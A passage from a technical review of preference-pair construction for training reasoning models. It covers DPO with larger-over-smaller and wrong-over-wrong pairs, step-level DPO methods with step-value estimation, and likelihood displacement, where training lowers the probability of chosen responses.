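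The chosen responses also had to reach a minimum quality, roughly that of a model not much worse than the 8B model being trained. Responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is 11.4 points worse on average, helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses predicted. The exact threshold is unknown because only one chosen model fell clearly below it. Once the chosen model was about as good as the 8B model, stronger ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model improved.

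Training the 8B model to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of either the 32B or the 14B model made it worse. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO makes good behaviour less likely when even the rejected response is much better than the model's own.

### The same rule for long reasoning traces

*Olmo 3* describes the same contrast between imitation and preference at a larger scale. Its developers took chosen traces from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Continued SFT on the chosen traces alone made the reasoning model worse on every task in the comparison, while DPO on the pairs improved it strongly in mathematics and code. The developers suggest that the model had already learned from better traces during SFT, so it had nothing left to gain from imitating Qwen3-32B.

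The same pairs may not improve another model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. At first, DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The cause was a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, not the pairs themselves. During DPO, the top expert changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on and 5% with it off. Once the developers switched it off, DPO improved helpfulness and left reasoning intact.

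In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in more detail on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that averages 71.1% on seven mathematics tests. Their weakest chosen traces came from s1-7B, which averages about 51%. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer these traces to ones from s1-3B improved it about as much as training it on pairs of verified correct and incorrect traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse. s1-7B scores about 20 points below Nemotron-8B, which should put it well under the threshold that Geng and colleagues found, so the threshold may not apply to reasoning models in the same form.

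Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used increasingly strong chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. A model judge rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, or how well each step follows from the one before. The gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected traces grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores rose steadily. The researchers attribute the gains to the wider gap. However, the rejected model never changed, so the chosen traces also improved as the gap widened. Varying both models, as in the 21 Qwen pairings, would show whether the gap or the quality of the chosen traces matters.

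Training on fewer pairs worked almost as well. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces and, for each quality, selected the 5,000 with the largest gap. On hard mathematics problems, the full set gave 60% accuracy, and the smaller sets came within 0.65 points of it. Even 1,000 pairs brought gains of up to 2.3 points. Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results, but the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and for overall strategy coherence were 87% the same, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Lee and colleagues also didn't test 5,000 random pairs, which might have done equally well.

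### When style gives the label away

Always using the same two models has a hidden cost. Suppose the larger model puts its final answer in a box in 90% of its traces and the smaller one does so in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often such a feature alone would identify the chosen trace, with ties broken at random:

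$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected traces with the feature. In the example, the accuracy is 80%, so DPO can reduce its loss considerably by teaching the model to draw boxes. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style stays the same. With many models, the boxed trace is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the shortcut becomes less reliable.

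The experiments support this concern. Training OLMo 2 1B on responses from many models, ranked by a model judge, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points. When the responses came from a single pair of models and model size was the label, the average change over several such pairs was −0.14 points. On GSM8K, the gain was 6.29 points with many models and 0.50 with a single pair. Six other small models also did worse with a single pair.

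The original dataset had both more models and a judge, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. But Curci and colleagues also added more models without a judge, and this recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained, so variety seems to matter by itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of the 3B and 1.5B pairs on Tülu 3. Part of the difference may come from reporting, since Geng and colleagues highlight their best pair and Curci and colleagues average over several. The trained models also differ, and both sides of a pair such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B may be far too strong for a 1B model, the same situation in which the 72B responses did harm. Either way, the rule needs a small trial on the model being trained before hundreds of thousands of pairs are generated.

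### Less wrong over more wrong

On very hard problems, every attempt may be wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can learn from such attempts in four tasks where some wrong answers are measurably closer to the truth than others. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models, removed the correct ones, had a model rank the rest, and trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs with DPO.

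Ranking the answers was the hard part. GPT-4o picked the less wrong answer in 56.2% of direct comparisons, or 62.4% after the researchers dropped pairs where its choice changed with the order of the answers. The best method, at 70.9%, was to have GPT-4o score the answers and keep only the 10% of pairs with the largest score differences. Judges were noticeably worse at ranking their own answers.

After training on pairs of its own wrong answers selected this way, Llama 3 8B found the shortest route 29.2% of the time, up from 14.2%. Its accuracy on a knowledge puzzle with three blanks to fill rose only from 55.5% to 58.4%. For comparison, Yao and colleagues also trained the model to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones, and it scored 80.5% on the puzzle but only 15.3% on the routes. Perhaps a model that rarely finds the shortest route has too few correct examples to learn from. The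 test sets contained only about 40 to 60 questions per task, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, pairs of wrong answers seem worth using mainly where correct answers are scarce.

### Can the wrong trace be the better teacher?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the chosen trace needs a correct answer. They took traces for 3,500 problems from Nemotron-4B, which is about as good at mathematics as Nemotron-8B, and built four training sets: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four appeared to help, even the set that trained the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Each raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics average above 71.1%, with correct over incorrect doing best at 73.0% and incorrect over incorrect doing worst at 71.9%.

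Geng and colleagues got the opposite result when they reversed their labels. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight tests. Training it to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised the average to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered it to 63.2.

The largest drop after that reversal was 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses. MATH scores fell by 0.7 points and GSM8K scores by 0.3, which is about four questions out of 1,319. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reversed pairs damage reasoning, and the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The two studies also reversed different kinds of pairs. One trained a model to prefer a weaker model's responses to a stronger model's, while the other trained a model to prefer wrong answers to right ones when both came from the same model.

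Neither study reports error bars or repeated runs for these comparisons. A rough calculation from the number of test questions and sampled answers gives a standard error of up to 0.7 points for the seven-test average, and up to 1.0 for the difference between two such averages. The gains are 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the smallest is below one standard error and the largest is just under two. The four sets differ by at most 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint (saved version) from each training run, which gave the trained models several chances at a lucky score and the starting model only one.

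The researchers' explanation is that the model learns from the quality of the reasoning, not from the answer. This is plausible for pairs with a real difference in quality, but it fits these results poorly. Correct answers usually come from better reasoning, so reversing which answer is preferred should usually reverse which reasoning is preferred too. The paper also gives no rule for choosing the preferred trace in the sets where both traces have the same result. If the choice was random, the preferred traces were no better on average. DPO's average update at the start of training would then be zero, because it would be as likely to raise a trace's probability as to lower it. A gain of 0.8 points from such pairs may just be measurement noise.

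Yao and colleagues also found no clear link between the accuracy of the labels and the gain in correct answers. On the route problem, perfectly accurate labels raised answer accuracy to only 18.2%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4o's imperfect ones. But the GPT-4o pairs had the largest score differences, which may have made up for some wrong labels.

The simplest remaining explanation for the gain from reversed answers is chance and checkpoint selection. A side effect of preference training that doesn't depend on the labels, such as a change in trace length, could also have contributed. Some of the wrong traces may also have contained better reasoning up to a final slip, as trace C does compared with trace B. Several runs with randomly assigned labels would help to decide. If they improved the model as much as the reversed pairs did, the ranking could not be the reason for the gain.

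### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends mostly on what the developers already have.

| Available material | Pairs to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, and a model that solves some of the problems | Its own correct attempts over its incorrect ones, with new attempts each round | False steps in the chosen traces |
| Worked solutions, but few correct attempts | The solution over a corrupted copy or a failed attempt | Whether the solutions are recognisable by their style |
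| No answers, but several larger and smaller models | Larger over smaller, with pairs from more than one family | Whether the chosen model is far weaker than the student, and whether style predicts the label |
| Only wrong attempts, and a judge | Less wrong over more wrong, keeping the largest gaps | The judge's accuracy on similar problems with known answers |

If more than one row applies, correct over incorrect is the safest start. It did best of the four combinations on Nemotron-8B and far better than pairs of wrong answers on the knowledge puzzle. Larger over smaller is the one to try when answers can't be checked or when SFT on the available traces has stopped helping.

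A trial with a few thousand pairs needs few resources, and two extra runs make it much more informative. The first is SFT on the chosen traces alone. If it does as well as DPO, the rejected traces add nothing. The second is DPO on the same pairs with random labels, which shows how much the score moves without any ranking to learn from. Both runs need the same number of seeds as the main one, and the developers should pick checkpoints using problems that aren't in the final test.

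## Comparing single steps instead of whole traces

A trace that reaches a wrong answer can be correct almost to the end. In the jacket problem, trace C makes its only mistake in the last addition. The label "A over C" doesn't show where that mistake is, so whole-trace DPO also makes the correct tax step less likely.

Longer traces can contain more correct steps before the mistake. If a model has a 5% chance of going wrong at each of ten steps, about 40% of its traces contain a mistake, and those traces start with four correct steps on average. Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites the lack of credit assignment in whole-trace DPO as a reason the method may not be enough for multi-step problems.

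One remedy is to start both traces with the same correct steps and compare only what follows:

| Shared beginning | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The discount leaves 40; the tax is 4; | together 44. | together 45. |

Developers can treat the steps two traces share as part of the problem and apply the ordinary DPO loss to the steps that follow. The loss depends only on each continuation's total log-probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Published methods differ mainly in how they choose the point where the traces diverge and how they decide which continuation is better.

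### Finding the first wrong step

Step-DPO, a 2024 method by Lai, Tian and colleagues, looks for the first mistake in a wrong trace. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, describe how it works:

1. Have GPT-4 or a person mark the first incorrect step.
2. Keep the correct steps before it as the shared beginning.
3. Pair the incorrect step with a correct next step, and leave out everything that follows.

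Because the loss itself is unchanged, Xu and colleagues consider Step-DPO more a way of building data than a new way of training.

The model itself can also look for the mistake. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had it continue four times from each step of a wrong trace. They labeled the first step from which no continuation reached the reference answer as the first wrong step, and discarded traces without such a step. Four continuations can easily give the wrong label. A correct but difficult step with a 30% success rate would fail all four times in 24% of cases, and a wrong step from which the model recovers 20% of the time would go undetected in 59%. However, Mistral 7B did no better with more continuations, scoring 71.0% on GSM8K with four and 70.1% with 32.

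Hwang and colleagues also tested how much of each continuation to put in the pair. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with DPO on pairs from about 15,000 GSM8K and MATH problems:

| Chosen | Rejected | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct trace | Whole wrong trace | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Correct next step only | First wrong step only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct steps up to the answer | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
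| Correct steps up to the answer | First wrong step only | 78.5% | 37.7% |

Comparing single steps, as Step-DPO does, scored less than a point higher than comparing whole traces. The best version did not train against the steps after the mistake. Hwang and colleagues argue that these steps may follow logically from a wrong number, so making them less likely could harm the model's coherence. Another explanation is that the chosen side of each pair in this version is usually much longer than the rejected side, so DPO can also reduce its loss by making every token more likely, which resembles imitating the correct solution.

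*MDPO* uses GPT-4 to find calculation errors, like the one in trace C. To find faulty inferences, like the one in trace D, it checks whether continuations fail more often after a step than before it. It treats any increase as a sign of a mistake, so it would flag many harmless steps by chance. The training set of 30,000 pairs also includes whole traces, so that the model still learns to write complete solutions.

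### Making errors from a chosen step onwards

Developers can start with a correct trace and cause a mistake instead of searching for one. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept the beginning of a correct trace up to a random step and let the model continue at a higher temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. They repeated this until a continuation gave a wrong answer. Starting at a high temperature produced garbled text, so they began at 1.1 and raised the temperature by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. The chosen step is only the earliest place the mistake can be, so the rejected part may begin with correct steps.

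Lu and colleagues trained one Mistral 7B model on about 18,000 of these pairs mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones. The model scored 80.1% on GSM8K and 47.7% on MATH, compared with 79.0% and 45.7% after DPO on 30,000 ordinary pairs. On two other versions of Mistral 7B, the gains over DPO with equal data ranged from 0.3 to 2.2 points. A 20-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH.

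The method assumes that a trace with the right answer has correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such traces by hand and found errors in only two of 369 steps. This is a much lower rate than Uesato and colleagues found, perhaps because many of the solutions used program code for the arithmetic. Lu and colleagues had also removed traces containing words such as "error" or "apologies".

### Estimating what a step is worth

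A step doesn't have to be simply right or wrong. Its value can be the share of continuations from it that reach the reference answer:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\text{continuations with the right answer}}{N}$$

Suppose a model has written "The discount leaves 40" and proposes three next steps. It then continues eight times from each:

| Next step | Right answers out of 8 | Estimated value | Standard error |
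|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 40 is 4. | 7 | 0.875 | 0.12 |
| Now add 10% for tax. | 5 | 0.625 | 0.17 |
| 10% of 50 is 5. | 1 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

The standard error of each estimate $\hat{v}$ is $\sqrt{\hat{v}(1-\hat{v})/8}$. The gap between the top and bottom steps is 0.75, more than four times its standard error of 0.17, so that pair is safe to train on. The top two steps are harder to rank. If their true values were 0.875 and 0.625, eight new continuations from each would reverse their order 6% of the time and produce a tie 12% of the time.

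Eight continuations per step is realistic. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used at least eight to label steps for its Step-DPO baseline. With eight per step, labeling 32 traces of ten steps each requires 2,560 continuations for a single problem.

Monte Carlo tree search reduces this work by concentrating on some of the steps. It treats alternative next steps as branches of a tree and favours branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After each attempt, it updates the values of all the steps on that path. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) pairs the highest-valued next step with the lowest-valued one at each depth. The values also include the model's own confidence that a step is correct. The paper uses conservative DPO and sets each label's assumed error rate from how often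 the search visited the two steps. If it visited the chosen step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, the assumed error rate is 10/40, or 25%.

In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced SVPO, which also takes step pairs from tree search but trains a value model alongside the language model. The value model learns to predict a step's value without any continuations, so it can guide the choice of steps when the language model solves new problems.

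The size of a value difference matters as well as its direction. *GPO* (2025) uses a step's advantage *A*, its value minus the average value of the steps that the reference model might write at that point. The paper proves that DPO on single steps ranked by advantage has the same best solution as training that weights each step's log-probability by $e^{A/\beta}$. If the three steps in the example were equally likely, the average value would be 0.54, and the top and bottom steps would have advantages of 0.33 and −0.42. With β = 0.5, their weights would be 1.95 and 0.43. *CPL* (2024) puts advantage estimates into the DPO loss. It also argues that methods that look only for the first error explore too few of the possible traces.

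### Weighting every step

Full-Step-DPO keeps whole traces but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. A reward model first gives step *i* a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. For a rejected trace, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

For a chosen trace, the minus signs disappear, so better steps get more weight. Suppose the three steps of trace C, which is rejected, score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the value that Xu and colleagues used, the weights are 28%, 30% and 42%, so more than half of the downward push still falls on the two correct steps. With γ = 5, the third step, which contains the wrong total, would get 95% of the push, but the method would then depend heavily on the reward model being right. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when γ was too high or too low.

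The weights add up to 1 in every trace, so a long trace no longer gets more total weight than a short one. Part of the method's benefit may come from this correction.

Xu and colleagues also found a way to train the reward model with less computation. They sampled 32 traces per problem and labeled every step with the result of its trace, without any extra continuations. All three steps of trace C would be labeled wrong, although two are right. But "the discount leaves 40" also appears in correct traces, so the reward model can learn how often such a step leads to the right answer. Estimating the labels from more continuations took much longer and changed accuracy by only about one point when the reward model chose among 15 solutions.

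### How much step comparisons add

The table shows accuracy after whole-trace DPO and after each step-level method.

| Method | Model | Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Explore, Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | About 15,000 problems | 74.8 → 78.5 | 34.9 → 37.7 |
| Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | About 30,000 pairs | 79.0 → 80.1 | 45.7 → 47.7 |
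| Tree search, Xie and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GSM8K and MATH training problems | 79.7 → 80.7 | 32.9 → 32.2 |
| SVPO, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | 15,000 problems | 78.9 → 81.7 | 57.1 → 59.5 |
| Step-DPO, tested by Xu and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | About 10,000 problems | 87.3 → 86.6 | 51.7 → 52.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | About 10,000 problems | 87.3 → 87.9 | 51.7 → 53.2 |
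| *MDPO* | Qwen2 7B | 30,000 pairs | 81.9 → 83.4 | 54.6 → 56.5 |

Most of the gains are between one and three points. The standard error of a difference is about one point on MATH and up to 1.6 on GSM8K, so few of the results are convincing on their own. Nearly all of them are positive, which is stronger evidence than any single result, though most come from the inventors of the methods.

Some of the gains also have other causes. SVPO's advantage fell to 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH without the term that ties the language model to the value model. MDPO uses a loss based on SimPO, which scored 82.1% and 54.9% on its own.

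A failing baseline can make a method look much better than it is. Whole-trace DPO reduced accuracy on three of Xu and colleagues' four models, all except DeepSeekMath. On Qwen2 7B, it cut GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to 27.3%. Step-DPO reached 88.4%, which was 61 points better than whole-trace DPO but only 0.1 points better than no preference training. In the MDPO comparison, where whole-trace DPO was stable, Step-DPO beat it by 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH.

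The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and the traces that Lu and colleagues checked had only about four steps each. Current reasoning models write much longer traces, which should make credit assignment more useful but also increase the compute it requires. At eight continuations per step, a 200-step trace would need 1,600 continuations.

### Ranking steps instead of scoring them

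In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used tree search to train small models in mathematics. A second model, called a process preference model, guided the search by scoring each step. They trained it on pairs of better and worse steps instead of exact target scores.

Sampling error is a good reason for this choice. Eight continuations are too few to tell whether a step is worth 0.6 or 0.7, so a model trained on exact values would fit the noise. They are enough to show that a step worth 0.9 is better than one worth 0.1, so training on clearly separated pairs keeps the reliable comparisons and leaves out the noisy ones.

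*rStar-Math* reports that avoiding naive step scores made the preference model more effective. After four rounds of training on 747,000 problems, the complete system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. Most of this gain could come from the search and the additional data, so it doesn't measure the benefit of ranking.

Chen and colleagues tested both training signals in SVPO's value model and found that exact values mattered more than rankings. When the search kept three partial solutions at a time, the full method scored 86.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy fell to 85.2% without the ranking loss and to 82.1% without the loss on exact values. On MATH, removing the loss on exact values cut accuracy from 67.2% to 56.7%.

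The researchers attribute this to the pairs, which only compared next steps that followed the same beginning. Such pairs can show that "10% of 40 is 4" is better than "10% of 50 is 5" after the same first step, but not how either compares with a step in another solution. A search that keeps several partial solutions has to make that comparison. Without exact values, keeping three partial solutions instead of one even lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 83.8% to 82.1%.

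### Prefixes that help other models finish

A more recent method ranks the beginnings of traces by how much they help other models. In June 2026, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, defined the gain from a prefix *p* (any beginning of a trace) as

$$g(x,p) = q(x,p) - q(x,\varnothing)$$

where *q*(*x*, *p*) is the share of attempts that succeed with the prefix and *q*(*x*, ∅) the share that succeed from scratch. If a small model solves the jacket problem in two of eight attempts on its own and in five of eight after "The discount leaves 40", the gain is 0.375.

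Zhou and colleagues measured gains with six small models, each of which continued every prefix eight times. They put the gains on a common scale, averaged them and turned them into about 280,000 pairs from 20,000 traces. When the difference was small or the small models disagreed, they marked the pair as a tie or dropped it. They then fitted a four-billion-parameter model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. They chose ranking because small differences are mostly noise and gains on different problems aren't comparable.

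Subtracting each small model's success rate from scratch has little effect on the labels, because both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem and the baseline cancels when their gains are compared. The labels therefore differ from ordinary continuation values mainly because they average over six models, which should make them less dependent on any one model.

The resulting model was useful in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 498 of 902 test problems after training with an answer check alone, 524 when the prefix scores provided an additional reward, and 483 when a conventional step reward model replaced the prefix scores. The difference was much larger on 5,700 hard problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, where an answer check gives almost no signal. After 20 training steps, the model trained only on prefix scores was about 21 points ahead. Zhou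 and colleagues didn't compare their method with whole-trace DPO.

Their labels took 6.7 million continuations. They estimate that Math-Shepherd, an earlier set of automatic step labels, needed 35.6 million from a larger model and 18.5 times as much computation.

### What step values measure

Most of these methods replace the worked solution but still need the reference answer. Self-Explore, Step-Controlled DPO, tree search and prefix gains all use it to decide whether a continuation succeeded. Xie and colleagues depended on it even more. With an example answer, their model's confidence ranked a correct MATH solution above an incorrect one 77% of the time, up from 48% without it. Adding reference solutions to the search as well raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. The trained model then scored 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, well above the scores in the table.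 Without reference solutions, step comparisons had no clear advantage over whole traces on these tests.

Continuation success also measures how useful a step is, not whether it is valid. Trace B starts with "The discount leaves 38", which is false, but this step would get a high value if the model often corrects the error or makes a second one that cancels it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid step can get a low value if the model can't use it. Zhou and colleagues see usefulness as the better target, because a correct step may not help solve the problem and an incomplete one can contain the key idea. That makes sense when only the final answer matters, but if people will rely on the reasoning, someone still has to check whether the steps are valid.

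Usefulness also depends on which model continues the trace. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their model with more weight on the weaker small models and another with more weight on the stronger ones. The version weighted toward weaker models was better at selecting solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was better at selecting solutions from the stronger Qwen2.5 32B.

A reward model trained on step values may learn something narrower than sound reasoning. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (December 2024) split each step into a thought in words and a calculation. They trained reward models on tree-search pairs, hiding different parts of the trace from each model. Llama 3 8B then proposed five candidates for each next step, and the reward model picked one.

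| What the reward model sees | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no words | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| The latest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Earlier steps and the next thought, without its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the words made no significant difference. The reward models did more than check arithmetic, since including earlier calculations improved the results, but a plan the model had not yet carried out helped little. A trace with sound calculations and a misleading explanation could therefore get a high score. The experiment used short school and competition problems, in which the calculations contain most of the argument. The words would matter much more in a proof or a legal analysis.

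Step rewards can also favour a particular length. Ma and colleagues' reward models tended to select shorter solutions. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on conventional step scores alone, it wrote longer and longer answers that scored well, while its accuracy fell.

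## When training makes the better trace less likely

DPO can fit its preference pairs well and still make the model worse at writing good traces, because its loss depends only on how much the chosen trace's log-probability changes relative to the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, if the chosen trace's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 3, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The model is then about seven times as likely as before to write the chosen trace. The margin and loss are the same if the chosen trace's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, but the chosen trace becomes about 150 times less likely.

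Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even though the loss is also falling. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on the same 100 chat pairs a thousand times. Between the first and last pass, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. The gap grew from 12 to 129, so training would have looked very successful from the loss alone.

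### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so other texts gain whatever probability the pair loses. The training loss doesn't determine which texts gain it, because it depends only on the traces in the training pairs.

A drop in the better trace's probability is harmless if the probability goes to equally good texts, for example from "The discount leaves 40; with the tax that makes 44" to the same solution in other words. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and they call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. They produced both kinds by training OLMo-1B on a single question with a one-word answer. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 96% to 27%, and other spellings of "yes" gained. When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped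 from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

A small fall in the average log-probability of the chosen traces is sometimes unavoidable. If the reference model already writes these traces exactly as often as they occur in the data, any change to the model lowers that average. This may partly explain why Pang and colleagues saw a steeper fall when they started DPO from a model that had already learned to imitate the chosen traces.

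Displacement is less likely to be harmless on reasoning problems than in chat. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a reasoning problem are correct. The jacket solution can be worded in many ways, but any response that ends in a number other than 44 is wrong.

### Why the chosen trace falls

Raising one trace and lowering another changes the same parameters, so the two updates interfere. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes them roughly in proportion to

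$$\Delta \log p(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log p(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

where the angle brackets again measure overlap. Suppose $g_w$ has length 2, $g_l$ has length 3 and their overlap is 4.8. The chosen trace then changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2, so both fall while the gap widens.

There are three main explanations for why training can make the chosen trace less likely. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) attributes this to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning a few changes turn one text into the other. Lahlou and colleagues' pairs with random digits are of this kind. Suppose the chosen trace says "the discount leaves 40; the tax is 4" and the rejected one says "the discount leaves 73; the tax is 4". DPO raises the probability of the final "4" after 40 and lowers it after 73. Each push is proportional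 to one minus the token's current probability. If the model gives the final "4" a probability of 0.95 after 40 and 0.60 after 73, the downward push is eight times as strong as the upward one (0.40 against 0.05). The network processes the two beginnings in similar ways, so the downward push can also make the correct tax step less likely after 40.

Razin and colleagues instead measured similarity inside the model. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

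$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the rejected response overlaps strongly with the chosen one, relative to the chosen one's overlap with itself. The formula has the same form as the one for the chosen trace above, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients.

To compare the two explanations, Razin and colleagues sorted chat pairs by each measure and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five levels of similarity. Training on pairs with higher CHES scores reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the pairs with the lowest scores increased it. Edit distance predicted almost nothing, since the chosen responses became more likely at nearly every level. This is strong evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, but it may still matter for pairs of long solutions that differ by one digit, which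 are rare in chat data.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed the third explanation, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. A model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training can therefore make a token less likely by lowering its score or by raising the others, and the gradient raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. The table shows one large training step that makes the number 38 less likely after "The discount leaves", in two invented cases.

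| Next token | 38 is rare: before | After | 38 is common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 80% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 15% | 9% | 15% | 20% |
| 30 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 38 (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 80% | 74% |

When 38 is likely, the step raises the probability of every alternative. When 38 is already unlikely, the step lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but lowers the probability of 40, the correct number, by much more, and all the lost probability goes to the most likely token. This effect should therefore get worse late in training, when rejected traces have become very unlikely, and should be weaker for pairs sampled from the current model.

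DPO also pushes the chosen token up, though, and Razin and colleagues objected that this cancels the squeezing in a single step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a fuller account of Ren and Sutherland's work, accepts this for two tokens that follow the same text. But the two responses in a pair soon diverge, so most of the pushes apply in different contexts and can't cancel completely. In a small simulation with 16 tokens and equally strong pushes in both directions, the predictions still became more concentrated.

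### What the tests favour

Squeezing best explains how the likelihood of responses outside the pair changes. Ren and Sutherland found that even random text became less likely during DPO, while the sequence of the model's top choices at every position became more likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Chosen responses fell by 11.9 in log-probability, rejected ones by 26.4 and unrelated ones by 27.6, while the top-choice sequence rose by 5.9. Similarity within a pair doesn't explain why unrelated responses fell so far.

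Squeezing alone doesn't explain the one-word experiments, in which both pushes apply after the same text, or why the CHES score predicts so well which pairs make chosen responses less likely. The two explanations are compatible. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that both a pair's own content and the other pairs matter. One step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely, as intended, but a step on many pairs made many of the chosen responses less likely.

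Training on two solutions to the same problem probably carries a particular risk of lowering the better one's probability, because the two repeat the same numbers, phrases and steps. Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response, since almost all embeddings overlap to some extent and each extra token adds to the total. A short correct solution paired with a long, wandering wrong one may therefore score high too. Sampling both traces from the current model should reduce squeezing, but it may also make the traces more alike. Razin and colleagues tested chat and safety data, so confirming the risk for reasoning traces would require measuring their CHES scores.

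### What to watch during training

The margin and the share of correctly ranked pairs can both improve while the chosen traces become less likely. The most direct way for developers to detect this is to plot the log-probability of the chosen traces separately from that of the rejected ones, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. An early rise may not last. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose at first and declined after about 1,000 steps. Early falls are more likely to continue. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found that 99.6% of the chosen responses whose log-probability fell during the first pass over the data saw it fall again in each of the next three.

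It also helps to check which tokens became less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. A drop of 5 in a trace's log-probability is less worrying if it comes from one unusual word than if every calculation has become less likely.

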